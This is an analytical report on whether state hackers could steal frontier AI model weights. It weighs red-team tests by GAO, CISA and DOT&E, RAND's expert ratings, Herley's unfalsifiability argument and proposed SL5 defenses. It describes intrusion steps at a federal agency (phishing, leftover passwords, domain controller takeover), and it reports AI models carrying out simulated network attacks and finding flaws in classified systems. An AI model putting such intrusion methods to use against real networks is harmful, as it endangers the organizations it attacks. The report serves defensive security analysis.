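Der Spiegel thought it safe to assume that ANT's hackers were constantly improving their tools, according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. The catalog supports this, since it lists many planned releases. GENIE's projected number of implants had quadrupled in five years, and TURBINE was meant to remove the shortage of operators that had held GENIE back. Anyone who judges today's NSA by documents from 2008 or 2013 will almost certainly underestimate it. The same is probably true of the Russian and Chinese services.

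Defenders have changed as well, partly because of the leaks. A manufacturer that finds its product in a spy agency's catalog can look for the weakness and fix it, and customers can inspect what they buy. The Bauman students, for example, learned to inspect hardware for physical implants and undocumented functions. iPhones in 2008 had nothing like Lockdown Mode. So even if we allow for growth in the capabilities shown in an old leak, we can't assume they would succeed against a current hardened network.

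We can't tell from either argument which side has gained more. An old leak sets a minimum for what a service knew how to do at the time, and a service rarely forgets a method. Whether the method still works depends on what it exploited. Attack software written for the iPhone of 2008 is useless against a current one, but companies still receive computers by delivery truck, and a service could still intercept them on the way. The leaks are therefore a better guide to attacks through suppliers and physical access than to attacks on any particular piece of software.

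## Do authorized attack tests give a fairer sample?

In a red-team test, attackers try to break into a network with the owner's permission to measure its defenses, and record what worked and what didn't. Red teams keep lists of their targets with the outcome of each attack, which no leak has supplied for a hacking service.

Authorized attack tests avoid several problems with the public record. The attacking team knows how many attempts it made and can record its failures, so it can calculate a success rate. Nobody has to guess who the attacker was. The team also has less reason to overstate how well the defenses worked than a company like Cloudflare has when describing its own success. Comparing the team's notes with what the defenders noticed gives direct evidence of the detection probability.

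But most test reports stay secret, so outsiders still see only a selection, and the testers are not a top-tier state.

### Weapons with default passwords

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed Pentagon tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. GAO picked test reports from every military service and several kinds of weapon rather than sampling at random. Nearly all the major programs that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that could have let an attacker disrupt the weapon's mission.

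In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems still used commercial software's default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on a target and won't care whether getting a password takes hours or days. The official is right, but the times do show how little effort the testers needed.

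The defenders often noticed nothing. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. On one system the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. On another, the testers forced a reboot, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

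At least one system did satisfactorily keep out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access, such as visitors on a ship.

The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. The tests GAO reviewed mostly imitated the first three, so a top-tier state could presumably have done at least as well. But the weapons tested were effectively unhardened. The Pentagon had long concentrated on protecting its networks and neglected the computers inside its weapons. One program had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the next test team used the unfixed flaws to take control. An organization can spend heavily on security and still leave a particular system almost undefended, so the size of a victim's budget is weaker evidence of how well the breached system was protected.

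### Five months inside a federal agency

In 2023 CISA tested a large US civilian agency by imitating a state attacker. CISA can do this without an agency's consent or advance notice, so such tests needn't depend on volunteers. A few trusted contacts at the agency knew about the attack, but its security team did not. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The testers used a known flaw in a web server to get into a group of machines running Solaris, an operating system. The agency had gone three months without installing the fix.
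2. They took over the whole Solaris group but couldn't get from there into the main Windows network, because they had no working credentials for it.
3. They sent phishing messages to employees who regularly dealt with the public. One employee fell for it, which gave the testers a Windows workstation.
4. On an open file share they found a list of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the accounts had extensive administrator rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years.
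5. Using these accounts, they worked their way to a domain controller, a server that manages the network's accounts, and copied the credentials for the entire Windows network.
6. They then used the agency's trusted connections to reach a computer at another federal organization.

If the test had ended after step 2, the agency could have claimed that its main network had kept the testers out. CISA thinks a patient attacker could probably have reached that network from the Solaris side anyway, by trying common passwords or using stolen ones.

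One defense, the agency's identity management system, caused the testers real trouble by blocking two common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The testers got around it partly by using accounts the agency had never enrolled in it. This is evidence that the agency had left gaps in the defense, but weaker evidence of how well the system would have worked with every account enrolled.

The defenders picked up signs of the testers during this phase, although CISA's summary says the testers went undetected. Security software quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff didn't always check its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behavior on the network without telling the security team. The testers noticed the investigation and moved their tools.

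After reaching their main goals, the testers imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention. Five months into the test, the security team still didn't appear to be investigating them, and CISA told it about the test. A real spy would not have told the agency, which might then have gone years without reporting a breach, or reported only the web server, the one part of the attack that its own forensics team had documented.

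CISA also tests organizations that ask for it. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes a test that a critical infrastructure organization requested. The testers took control of a domain controller and a screen that operators use to run industrial equipment, according to CISA's accompanying alert (2024).

### Military commands in exercises

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sends red teams against military networks during major exercises. Of the targets in these published tests, military commands' networks are probably the closest to hardened ones. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes the results for fiscal year 2023, when the office assessed four of the military services and nine combatant commands, which run American military operations.

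DOT&E found that perimeter defenses, which are meant to keep attackers out of the network, were effective at most of the commands and services. Red teams that got past them generally succeeded. But several commands had become better at keeping the teams out and detecting them quickly, and defenders stopped more attacks than before from reaching their goals. Some well-defended enclaves, which are separately protected parts of a network, had also improved over several rounds of testing.

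Those enclaves had adopted parts of "zero trust", an approach in which defenders assume attackers are already in the network and protect the data inside as well as the perimeter. DOT&E wrote in its report on 2022 that even partial use of zero trust, with well-trained defenders, could help commands keep operating during an attack.

This is some of the better public evidence that defenders can stop a capable attacker partway. But "most", "generally" and "a greater number" are too vague to give a success rate. DOT&E also thinks a persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". That supports the pessimists on intrusions but doesn't settle the question of breaches.

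The phrase "given enough time" matters because exercises usually last only one or two weeks. Suppose a red team has a 10 percent chance of getting in each week. It will succeed in 19 percent of two-week exercises, while an equally skilled attacker who keeps trying for a year will succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Now suppose that after each week without a break-in, there is also a 10 percent chance that the defenders notice the attacker and shut them out for good. The two-week success rate falls only to 18 percent, but the one-year rate falls to 53 percent, so a short exercise would barely distinguish the two networks.

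DOT&E tries to deal with this through "persistent cyber operations", in which red teams stay on military networks for longer and move more stealthily. These teams pass their access on to the teams in the exercises. An exercise team may therefore succeed within two weeks because a persistent team had already done the slow work, so the length of the exercise can also mislead by making the attack look faster than it was.

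### Most results stay secret

The Pentagon runs many more tests than the public can read about. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 summary, *Cyber Assessments*, draws on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and more than 60 other cybersecurity test events, and its *Cyber Assessment Program* counts 45 assessments in fiscal 2021. But each assessment in 2023 had its own classified report, and for 2024 DOT&E lists assessments of the Navy and the US European Command by title and date.

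More recent reports give no more detail about individual systems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) leaves the cyber results for the F-22A fighter to classified reports. Its entry on the KC-46A tanker lists two adversarial cybersecurity assessments that the Air Force completed in December 2024, but not their results. Because tests can be counted whether or not they succeed, someone with access to all the classified reports could perhaps calculate how often red teams reach their goals, but outsiders can't.

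Selective publication can bias the results in either direction. GAO reports that details of flaws in weapons already in service are usually Top Secret, so some of the worst findings are never published. CISA publishes accounts of its tests to teach other organizations. A test in which the defenders caught the team on the first day would offer fewer lessons about what to fix, so CISA's published cases probably make defenses look weaker than a full set would.

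### An AI model on a simulated network

Simulations avoid some of these problems because a tester can repeat the same attack and publish every outcome. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has AI models attack a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May.

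With three successes in ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent. If both versions had the same 45 percent chance of finishing, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The newer version may well be better, but these two scores alone are weak evidence of it.

A completed run shows that the model can carry out this attack from beginning to end. How much it shows about a real network depends on whether the simulated network had defenders who looked for the intruder and could remove it. A model that can set off alarms without consequences has a much easier task than a spy who must stay hidden for months.

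### Which way the tests mislead

Red-team tests differ from a top-tier state attack in several ways, which don't all point in the same direction:

| Feature of the tests | How it makes defenses look, compared with a top-tier attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some organizations choose to be tested | Unclear | Volunteers may be unusually careful, or may already suspect a problem |
| Testers have only days or weeks | Stronger | A state can keep trying for years |
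| Some routes are off limits | Stronger | A state can attack suppliers, bribe staff or tamper with equipment |
| Red teams lack staff and tools | Stronger | A top-tier service has more of both |
| Testers start with access or inside information | Weaker | The test skips a step at which the attack might have failed |
| The system is still under development | Weaker | The owner may fix the flaws before anyone uses it |
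| Testers lose little if somebody catches them | Weaker | A state may give up rather than expose its methods |

Testers can face severe limits. GAO describes one team that had only 41 hours with a system, and another that wasn't allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Pentagon couldn't independently assess the commercial clouds it was moving classified data to, because it had limited access to the providers' infrastructure.

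Pentagon red teams have also struggled to keep up with state attackers. In 2019 DOT&E saw a "widening gap" between the two. Over the several years to 2023, the teams lost many of their most experienced members, and DOT&E expected that replacing them would take many more years.

Some weapon program officials objected that the tests were too hard, because testers got more information and access than a real attacker would have. The test organizations and NSA officials told GAO that the added information and access make up for the testers' lack of time and money. This is a good answer for a top-tier state, which could recruit an insider or spend a year studying the design. But a test that starts inside the network can't show how hard it is to get in, which may be the most difficult part of attacking a hardened network.

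Because of these limits, we usually learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If a small team with two weeks and public tools takes over a network from outside, a top-tier state could almost certainly do the same. If that team fails, the state might still succeed, so the tests are much better at finding networks a state could get into than ones it couldn't.

Even the successful tests are limited evidence, because the testers in the most detailed accounts relied on known flaws, old passwords and unread alerts. They didn't need to find out whether they could succeed without those mistakes. To learn that, a strong team would have to spend months attacking a network whose owner had already fixed the problems from earlier tests, and somebody would have to publish the result whether or not the team got in. The Pentagon's long-running operations and its repeatedly tested enclaves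 come closest, but the detailed reports on them are classified.

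## What supports the claim that no organization can keep out a top-tier state?

People who think no organization can keep out a top-tier state cite known breaches and three other arguments. They argue that an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, that experts rate the strongest states' chances very highly, and that these states have ways of getting in that most defenders don't guard against. None of these three arguments appears to depend on which breaches became public.

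### Who says what

Most published statements about state attackers are narrower than the claim that no organization can keep them out. The table below sorts the statements by three versions of that claim: (a) no organization can ever keep out a top-tier state, (b) no internet-connected organization can do so with today's commercial products, and (c) today's AI developers could not withstand a top-priority operation by such a state.

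Two of the statements come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. RAND's report includes two more, a remark by the security researcher Mark Dowd from a 2022 talk and a US intelligence assessment from 2023.

| Who | Statement | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the experts RAND interviewed | No system could ever be a significant hurdle to a leading state's top-priority operation | (a) |
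| DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office | A persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time" | Close to (a), but only for intrusions |
| RAND, in its chapter on security levels | Defending an internet-connected system against a capable state is "not currently feasible" with off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles | (b) |
| RAND, in its summary | Protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible" | (b), without the limit to commercial products |
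| RAND, on its highest security level | Achieving SL5 is "currently not possible" | (c) |
| Thiergart, in a 2025 talk | The leading AI labs are not safe from a state that makes them a priority target | (c) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Current security "may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers" | A weak form of (c) |
| US intelligence agencies | Several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure | None |
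| Dowd | With a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability" | None |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Securing weights against top-tier attackers is "one of the hardest problems in AI security" | None |

The only outright statement of (a) in the table comes from experts whom RAND doesn't name, and other interviewees strongly disagreed with them.

RAND's summary makes a stronger claim than its chapter on security levels, because it omits the qualification about off-the-shelf products. Someone who quotes only the summary could take the claim to cover every possible defense. But RAND recommends special hardware and isolated networks for this problem, so it evidently thinks better defenses are worth building.

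Dowd's remark is also easy to misread. He means that a persistent attacker will eventually find a flaw somewhere in the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach. RAND concludes that defenders should expose much less.

### One success in many tries

Suppose that each attempt on a network has a 5 percent chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 60 attempts include at least one success is:

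1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a defender stops 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in 59 attempts. For any fixed success rate above zero, that chance approaches 100 percent as the attempts continue, which is why this argument seems to prove that no organization can keep out a top-tier state.

The calculation is correct, but the 5 percent is invented. If each attempt had a 0.1 percent chance, 60 of them would succeed only 6 percent of the time, and the attacker would need almost 3,000 to reach 95 percent. The result also changes a great deal if we keep the 5 percent and drop one of the other assumptions:

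| What differs from the simple case | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Half of all networks have a flaw that gives each attempt a 10% chance, and the rest have none | 50% |
| After each failure, there is a 10% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good | 34% |
| The defenders learn from each failure and cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 40% |
| The attacker can afford only four attempts | 19% |

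In the second row, the average attempt still has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, but the attempts on any one network are no longer independent. If the network has no flaw that this attacker can use, the 60th attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn enough from early failures to do better later.

In the fourth row, the attacker's chance of getting in would stay at about 40 percent even with unlimited attempts, because later attempts would have almost no chance of succeeding. The claim that a state will always get in eventually therefore assumes that defenders don't improve fast enough. That may be true, because companies keep adding software, which brings new flaws.

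The last row is about cost. RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. If every attempt used up one of the most expensive, 60 attempts would cost $150 million. An OC5 operation, with $1 billion, could pay for that, but a standard state operation, with $10 million, could pay for only four attempts. RAND notes that states develop and reuse their own tools, so an extra attempt often costs them much less than the market price. Cost probably restrains a state's routine operations much more than the few it cares about most.

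RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops half the attempts that reach it, and the attacker has to start again from the outside after every failure, an attacker who tries sixty times will almost certainly get through two layers at least once. The chance of getting through four layers is 98 percent, but the chance of getting through eight is only 21 percent.

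However, an intruder who gets through three layers may be able to stay there and work on the fourth. Getting through all eight then takes eight successes in 60 coin tosses, which is practically certain. So eight layers help much more if the defenders can find and remove intruders who have got through only some of them.

The layers may not be independent either. Experts told RAND that some organizations with many layers still give a few people "break glass" access, such as access to all the encryption keys, for emergencies or legal requests. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts can bypass several layers at once.

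The argument from repeated attempts is a good reason to expect intrusions at a large company with thousands of employees and internet-connected machines, but a much weaker reason to expect a breach of a small, isolated network whose owners look for intruders and fix what they find.

### How RAND rated 38 attack routes

RAND asked experts how likely an operation in each of its five attacker categories would be to succeed with each of 38 ways of getting closer to a company's model weights. It scored the answers from 1 to 5, with each score covering 20 percentage points. Here are six of the 38 routes:

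| Route | Amateurs (OC1) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Services and equipment the company uses | Up to 20% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a recruit on the staff | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
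| Defeating the physical protection of hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

RAND rated 20 of the 38 routes at over 80 percent for top-tier states (OC5). For amateurs, it rated 28 at no more than 20 percent and none above 60. RAND told the experts to assume that the target was an average technology firm with widely available security, equivalent to SL1. The ratings therefore show that a top-tier state has many ways into a poorly protected company, which hardly anybody disputes, but they aren't strong evidence that no organization can keep one out.

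The one exception to this assumption is that if a route involves beating a particular defense, the experts were to assume that the company has that defense. The rating for air-gapped networks therefore assumes an air gap, and 60 to 80 percent is a high estimate. But the rest of the company is still at SL1, so its staff might carry infected USB drives across the gap without anyone checking.

The ratings count a route as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Many of these routes are steps in the same theft, and one good defense may block several of them, so it would be a mistake to combine the ratings as if each were a separate chance of stealing a model. If twenty routes were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of success, all of them would fail only about once in 100 trillion operations.

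The ratings come from interviews with 32 experts, according to RAND's chapter on methods, or 31, according to its conclusion. Six were government specialists in information security, and 14 worked at frontier AI companies. RAND describes how it arrived at the scores:

1. The experts gave their first estimates.
2. RAND drew up tentative scores and asked for corrections.
3. Experts discussed the scores with each other in workshops.
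4. RAND settled on a rough average. Some experts had given ranges or comments instead of numbers, so it calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. They agreed much more about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5, so the ratings are least certain for the states the argument is about.

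Expert judgment can still add information that no public list contains. RAND included a few attack routes because several experts said that attackers had used them, although there was no public evidence. People with access to secret cases may well know better than outsiders what states can do. But outsiders can't check what these experts know, and breach investigators see few of the attacks that failed.

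RAND also disregarded opinions that contradicted existing evidence. Its example is an expert who calls an attack route infeasible for a category of attacker that has already used it several times. This rule is sensible, but it probably corrects low ratings more often than high ones, because the failed attacks that might contradict a high rating rarely become known. The ratings therefore depend partly on the case record and may share some of its bias.

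### Zero-days, suppliers, insiders and break-ins

There is good evidence that top-tier states have zero-days. RAND reports that since 2014, investigators have caught attackers using an average of 30 a year, not counting those that went unnoticed. One company that trades in them claims to have received more than 15,000 submissions in eight years. Chinese law requires anyone who finds a flaw to tell the state before telling the product's maker, so China's government probably learns of most flaws found there before a fix exists.

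Zero-days can also stay useful for a long time. In a 2017 RAND study, the median time between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider detecting it was five years. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, a service with 50 zero-days would lose only six or seven in a year, and it might replace those easily.

The number of zero-days an attacker has makes a large difference. An attacker with two might get past the first defense and then run into another or set off an alarm. An attacker with 50 may have one for the firewall, another for the monitoring software and several more for the machines inside. RAND concludes that monitoring software and a modest number of layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but not one with 50.

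This strongly supports (b), because an internet-connected company usually runs a lot of commercial software that outsiders can reach. It supports (a) less well, because a flaw in a web browser is useless against a machine without one, and RAND's plan for SL4 no longer relies on ordinary software being secure at the most critical points. Experts also disagreed about how many attackers have zero-days in such numbers.

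An attacker who can't reach a network over the internet may need a supplier, an insider or a way into the building. States have used suppliers. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened the products it sold, so they could read a customer's encrypted messages however well the customer guarded the devices. Criminals can use suppliers too. The thieves who stole card data from Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

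For an OC5 operation, RAND rated bribery, extortion and placing a recruit on the staff at over 80 percent each. The experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk and largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions on supplier, physical and human routes varied widely. The evidence is therefore weakest for the routes that matter most against an isolated network.

The argument from repeated attempts applies less well to burglary and recruiting insiders. An intelligence service can send thousands of phishing messages from home, but it can't attempt 60 break-ins at the same building, and an employee who reports an attempted bribe may expose the whole operation. However, the service may need only one attempt if it recruits the right person, since an administrator can already get past most of the layers of defense.

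### Why nobody can refute version (a)

In some forms, (a) can never be refuted, whatever happens. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to know why lists of security advice keep growing and almost never get shorter. His proof goes roughly like this:

1. Let *Y* be the set of all systems that will never suffer a breach.
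2. If we see a breach, we know that the system is not in *Y*.
3. If we have seen no breach, one may still happen tomorrow. Nobody can ever observe that a system is in *Y*.
4. Now take a claim of the form "everything lacking *X* is insecure", where *X* might be a long password. To refute it, we would have to find a system that lacks *X* and is nevertheless in *Y*.
5. By step 3, we can never observe that any system is in *Y*. No observation can therefore refute the claim.

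Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online store for 15 years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because somebody may guess it next year.

Herley argues that a mathematical proof that *X* is necessary wouldn't help, because its assumptions must already contain the conclusion in some form. For example, we could prove that short passwords are insecure by assuming that an attacker will try them all. But nobody can refute that assumption either, since an attacker who hasn't tried them yet may still do so.

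According to version (a), every organization is insecure against a top-tier state, whatever its defenses, so *Y* is empty. This is an even stronger claim than "everything lacking *X* is insecure". If an organization has gone 20 years without a known breach, a believer in (a) can reply that no state has tried hard enough, that a state got in unnoticed, or that one will get in later. Any of these may be true, but with all three replies available, no possible record could disprove (a).

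An organization that held off a top-priority operation would disprove (a) only if we agreed beforehand when the operation ends and what counts as failure. If "ever" includes all future operations, no finished operation can settle whether (a) is true. Herley also warns about the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because after any failed attack somebody can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

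Changing "will get in" to "could get in" leaves the claim just as hard to refute, because nobody can observe that a breach is impossible. The two wordings also differ in meaning. Herley cites a textbook which teaches that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can", and he points out that few people would deny that some things that can happen never do.

A claim can be impossible to refute and still have excellent support, so Herley's proof doesn't show that (a) is false or unreasonable. Nobody can refute "everyone alive today will die" by pointing to a living person, but we have good reason to believe it because practically everyone born before 1900 has died. We know this from fairly complete records of people born long ago, whereas we have no such records of the organizations that states attacked long ago, including those that kept the attackers out.

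Another objection is that evidence can matter without refuting a claim. The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule and upper limits show that known failed attacks can make a high success rate less plausible, even if they never rule out a future breach. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Herley to dismiss all evidence about security. Herley also considers the weaker claim that a measure improves security, and finds that it too is impossible to refute unless somebody says in advance when the measure should make a visible difference.

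Assuming that a state will get in can be a good rule for designers, but that is not evidence that a state will get in everywhere. Zero trust is built on a similar assumption. A security chief might argue that when a theft would be disastrous, it is safer to assume the worst, even if a few precautions prove unnecessary. Herley partly agrees, since he accepts that neglecting any defense may be an unacceptable risk for very valuable targets.

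### A version that somebody could test

Herley's problem disappears once a claim has a deadline and clear conditions. Here is how a pessimist could turn (a) into something that evidence could contradict:

| Part of the claim | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A sufficiently motivated state | 100 experienced specialists |
| Budget | Whatever it takes | $10 million |
| Period | Eventually | Within 12 months |
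| Asset | The organization | A complete copy of one model's weights |
| Chance of success | They can always get in | At least 80% |

The people, money and time in the right-hand column match RAND's OC4. Somebody could test the claim by hiring ten such teams to attack ten networks with the same kind of protection. Each network would hold a dummy file in place of the weights, and a team would succeed only if it brought back a copy. If the claim were true, there would be about a 3 percent chance of five or fewer successes, so that result would be good evidence against it.

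The test could cost $100 million, which is less than some companies have spent on training a single model. The same test for OC5 could cost $10 billion, take years and require expertise that only a few governments have. So although a pessimist can state the claim about top-priority operations clearly enough to test, outsiders have no realistic way to test it.

Versions (b) and (c) are closer to testable than (a) because (b) names a type of technology, (c) names a small group of companies, and both concern the present. They still need a budget, a deadline and a definition of success. Without these, a lab that repels an attack and a critic who says the lab was never secure could both claim to be right.

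### The case that a defender could succeed

Some specialists think an AI developer could hold off even a top-priority operation. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, defines SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal less cautiously, as security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors".

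Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and staff checks. The program would aim to stop "the overwhelming majority of threat actors" and give the United States the option of securing AI systems against the most capable states as well. Nevo also co-wrote the RAND report that pessimists often quote. He and his colleagues wrote there that many Security Level 5 measures still needed development, but that they had left out solutions requiring novel research. They therefore seem to have seen Security Level 5 mainly as a large engineering project.

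The most persuasive part of the draft standard is its answer to the argument from repeated attempts. Weights are very large files, and the design physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave where they are stored. An intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in less than three hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware let out only ten kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than three years. A single intrusion would then succeed only if it went unnoticed for years. Thiergart and colleagues say that the limit should work even if other defenses fail.

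The limit leaves other ways to steal a model. Larger transfers between enclaves go on encrypted disks, so an insider might try to take a disk and the key. The limit also helps much less with secrets that fit in a small file, such as a new training method. The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, which makes theft by one insider harder but doesn't stop two who cooperate.

Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that today's best methods for spotting maliciously altered training data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that it is uncertain whether research will solve the problem. The AI chips on sale also fall short of what SL5 requires. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, partly rely on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers don't design for an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. According to the draft,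 such protections take years to develop.

The evidence for SL5 consists mainly of engineering arguments and expert review. Thiergart and colleagues spent nine months on workshops and research with a technical group of about 100 people, and built on existing government rules for classified facilities. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others, but note that being named is not an endorsement. Involving people who know how states attack makes obvious mistakes less likely. But experts also helped produce RAND's pessimistic ratings, and the SL5 design is still a plan, so it has no record of stopping attacks.

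Herley's argument also applies to claims about which measures would keep a state out. A single breach could refute the claim that "these measures are enough to keep a state out", so that claim is more informative than (a). The claim that measures "could plausibly thwart" a state is much harder to refute, because whoever made it could reply after a breach that success had been plausible. RAND describes its lists of measures as estimated minimum requirements, but if a lab stayed safe for years without one of them, that would not prove the measure unnecessary.

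According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock data centers in coordination with frontier labs. The team could let skilled attackers try to steal a dummy file from one. If they succeeded, the test would reveal a weakness before anybody relied on the design. It would be encouraging if they failed, but as in other red-team tests, that would be much weaker evidence.

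## How far do breaches of government agencies tell us about AI laboratories?

No top-tier state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. People who want to know whether an AI lab could prevent such a theft therefore look at state breaches of government agencies. They often conclude that if the CIA can't keep a state out, a company founded in 2021 certainly can't.

Agencies and labs both run many networks with very different levels of protection, so it is fairer to compare similar parts. An agency's office email resembles a lab's staff chat, and its closest match to the machines that hold a lab's weights is a classified network. The December 2026 intrusion into an unclassified CIA system is therefore some evidence of how a lab's office network might fare, but little evidence of how secure its weights are.

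### Nine differences

| | Government agency | AI lab | Does this make the lab easier or harder to breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sprawl of systems | Some systems are decades old | Mostly new, but growing very fast | Harder, for now |
| People with access | Many people can read some of the secrets | Many can use the model, few need to copy the weights | Harder, for weights |
| Vetting | Background investigations | Ordinary hiring checks, mostly | Easier |
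| Air gaps | Usual for classified networks | Rare, because customers reach the models online | Easier |
| Help from intelligence services | Routine | Limited | Easier |
| Speed of work | Slow | Fast | Easier, mostly |
| Suppliers | Many | Many, and some of them run the models | Easier |
| Value to a state | Spread over many secrets | Concentrated in a few files | Easier, because attackers try harder |
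| Duty to disclose | Must tell Congress about major incidents | Depends on the incident and the company | Little direct effect |

One difference can outweigh several others, so counting the entries in the last column wouldn't show which target is weaker. A good air gap, for example, may matter more than the age of the machines behind it.

Anthropic's clearest advantage over a government agency is that it is younger. When CISA tested a federal agency in 2023, it got in partly through accounts whose passwords nobody had changed in over eight years. Anthropic has not existed long enough to have passwords that old. But its computing capacity is spreading across providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Anthropic said this itself in an August 2026 risk report, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

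A lab also needs to show its secret to fewer people than an agency does. Analysts have to read a secret report to use it, and roughly four million people hold US security clearances, though most can see very little. A lab can let millions of customers use a model without showing them its weights.

It is harder to say how many people could get at those weights if they tried. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* asked about staff at the cloud companies whose machines process the weights. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out Anthropic's safety commitments.) Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that a 14 May update had addressed the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the policy covers. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts the cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated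 ones. If that is right, the policy doesn't cover threats from some people outside Anthropic who may be able to reach the weights.

Governments can investigate an applicant's debts and foreign contacts, and imprison people who leak. A company can do much less, and it may leave the checks to its contractors. Between May 2025 and April 2026, around 50,000 people at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers used its models with no vetting except the suppliers' own. They could talk to the models but had no access to the weights. Government vetting also fails. Edward Snowden and the programmer who leaked the CIA's Vault 7 files both had clearances.

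The next difference, isolation, is only partial, because some of a lab's models already run on classified networks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance and an approved network. The strongest of them was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the company's best model at the time. Breaches of classified networks are direct evidence about how safe these copies are. A drawback of isolation here is that Anthropic did not monitor how people used them.

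Classified networks may also be weaker inside than their reputation suggests. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an official's statement in June 2026 that the model had found flaws in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner had already made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the model had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He said the head of the NSA had told him this, but the NSA declined to comment, and a model can find flaws without breaking in. If the testers started the model inside the isolated networks, they didn't test the air gaps.

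If at least the official's milder claim is right, a breach of a classified network would be weaker evidence that a state could breach a lab that builds a good enclave from scratch. The lab could also use its best model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has a model that good.

Government agencies routinely get warnings from intelligence services. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the two companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. A company can't count on getting these. The month news of the Mythos tests came out, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic complied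 by switching the models off for all customers.

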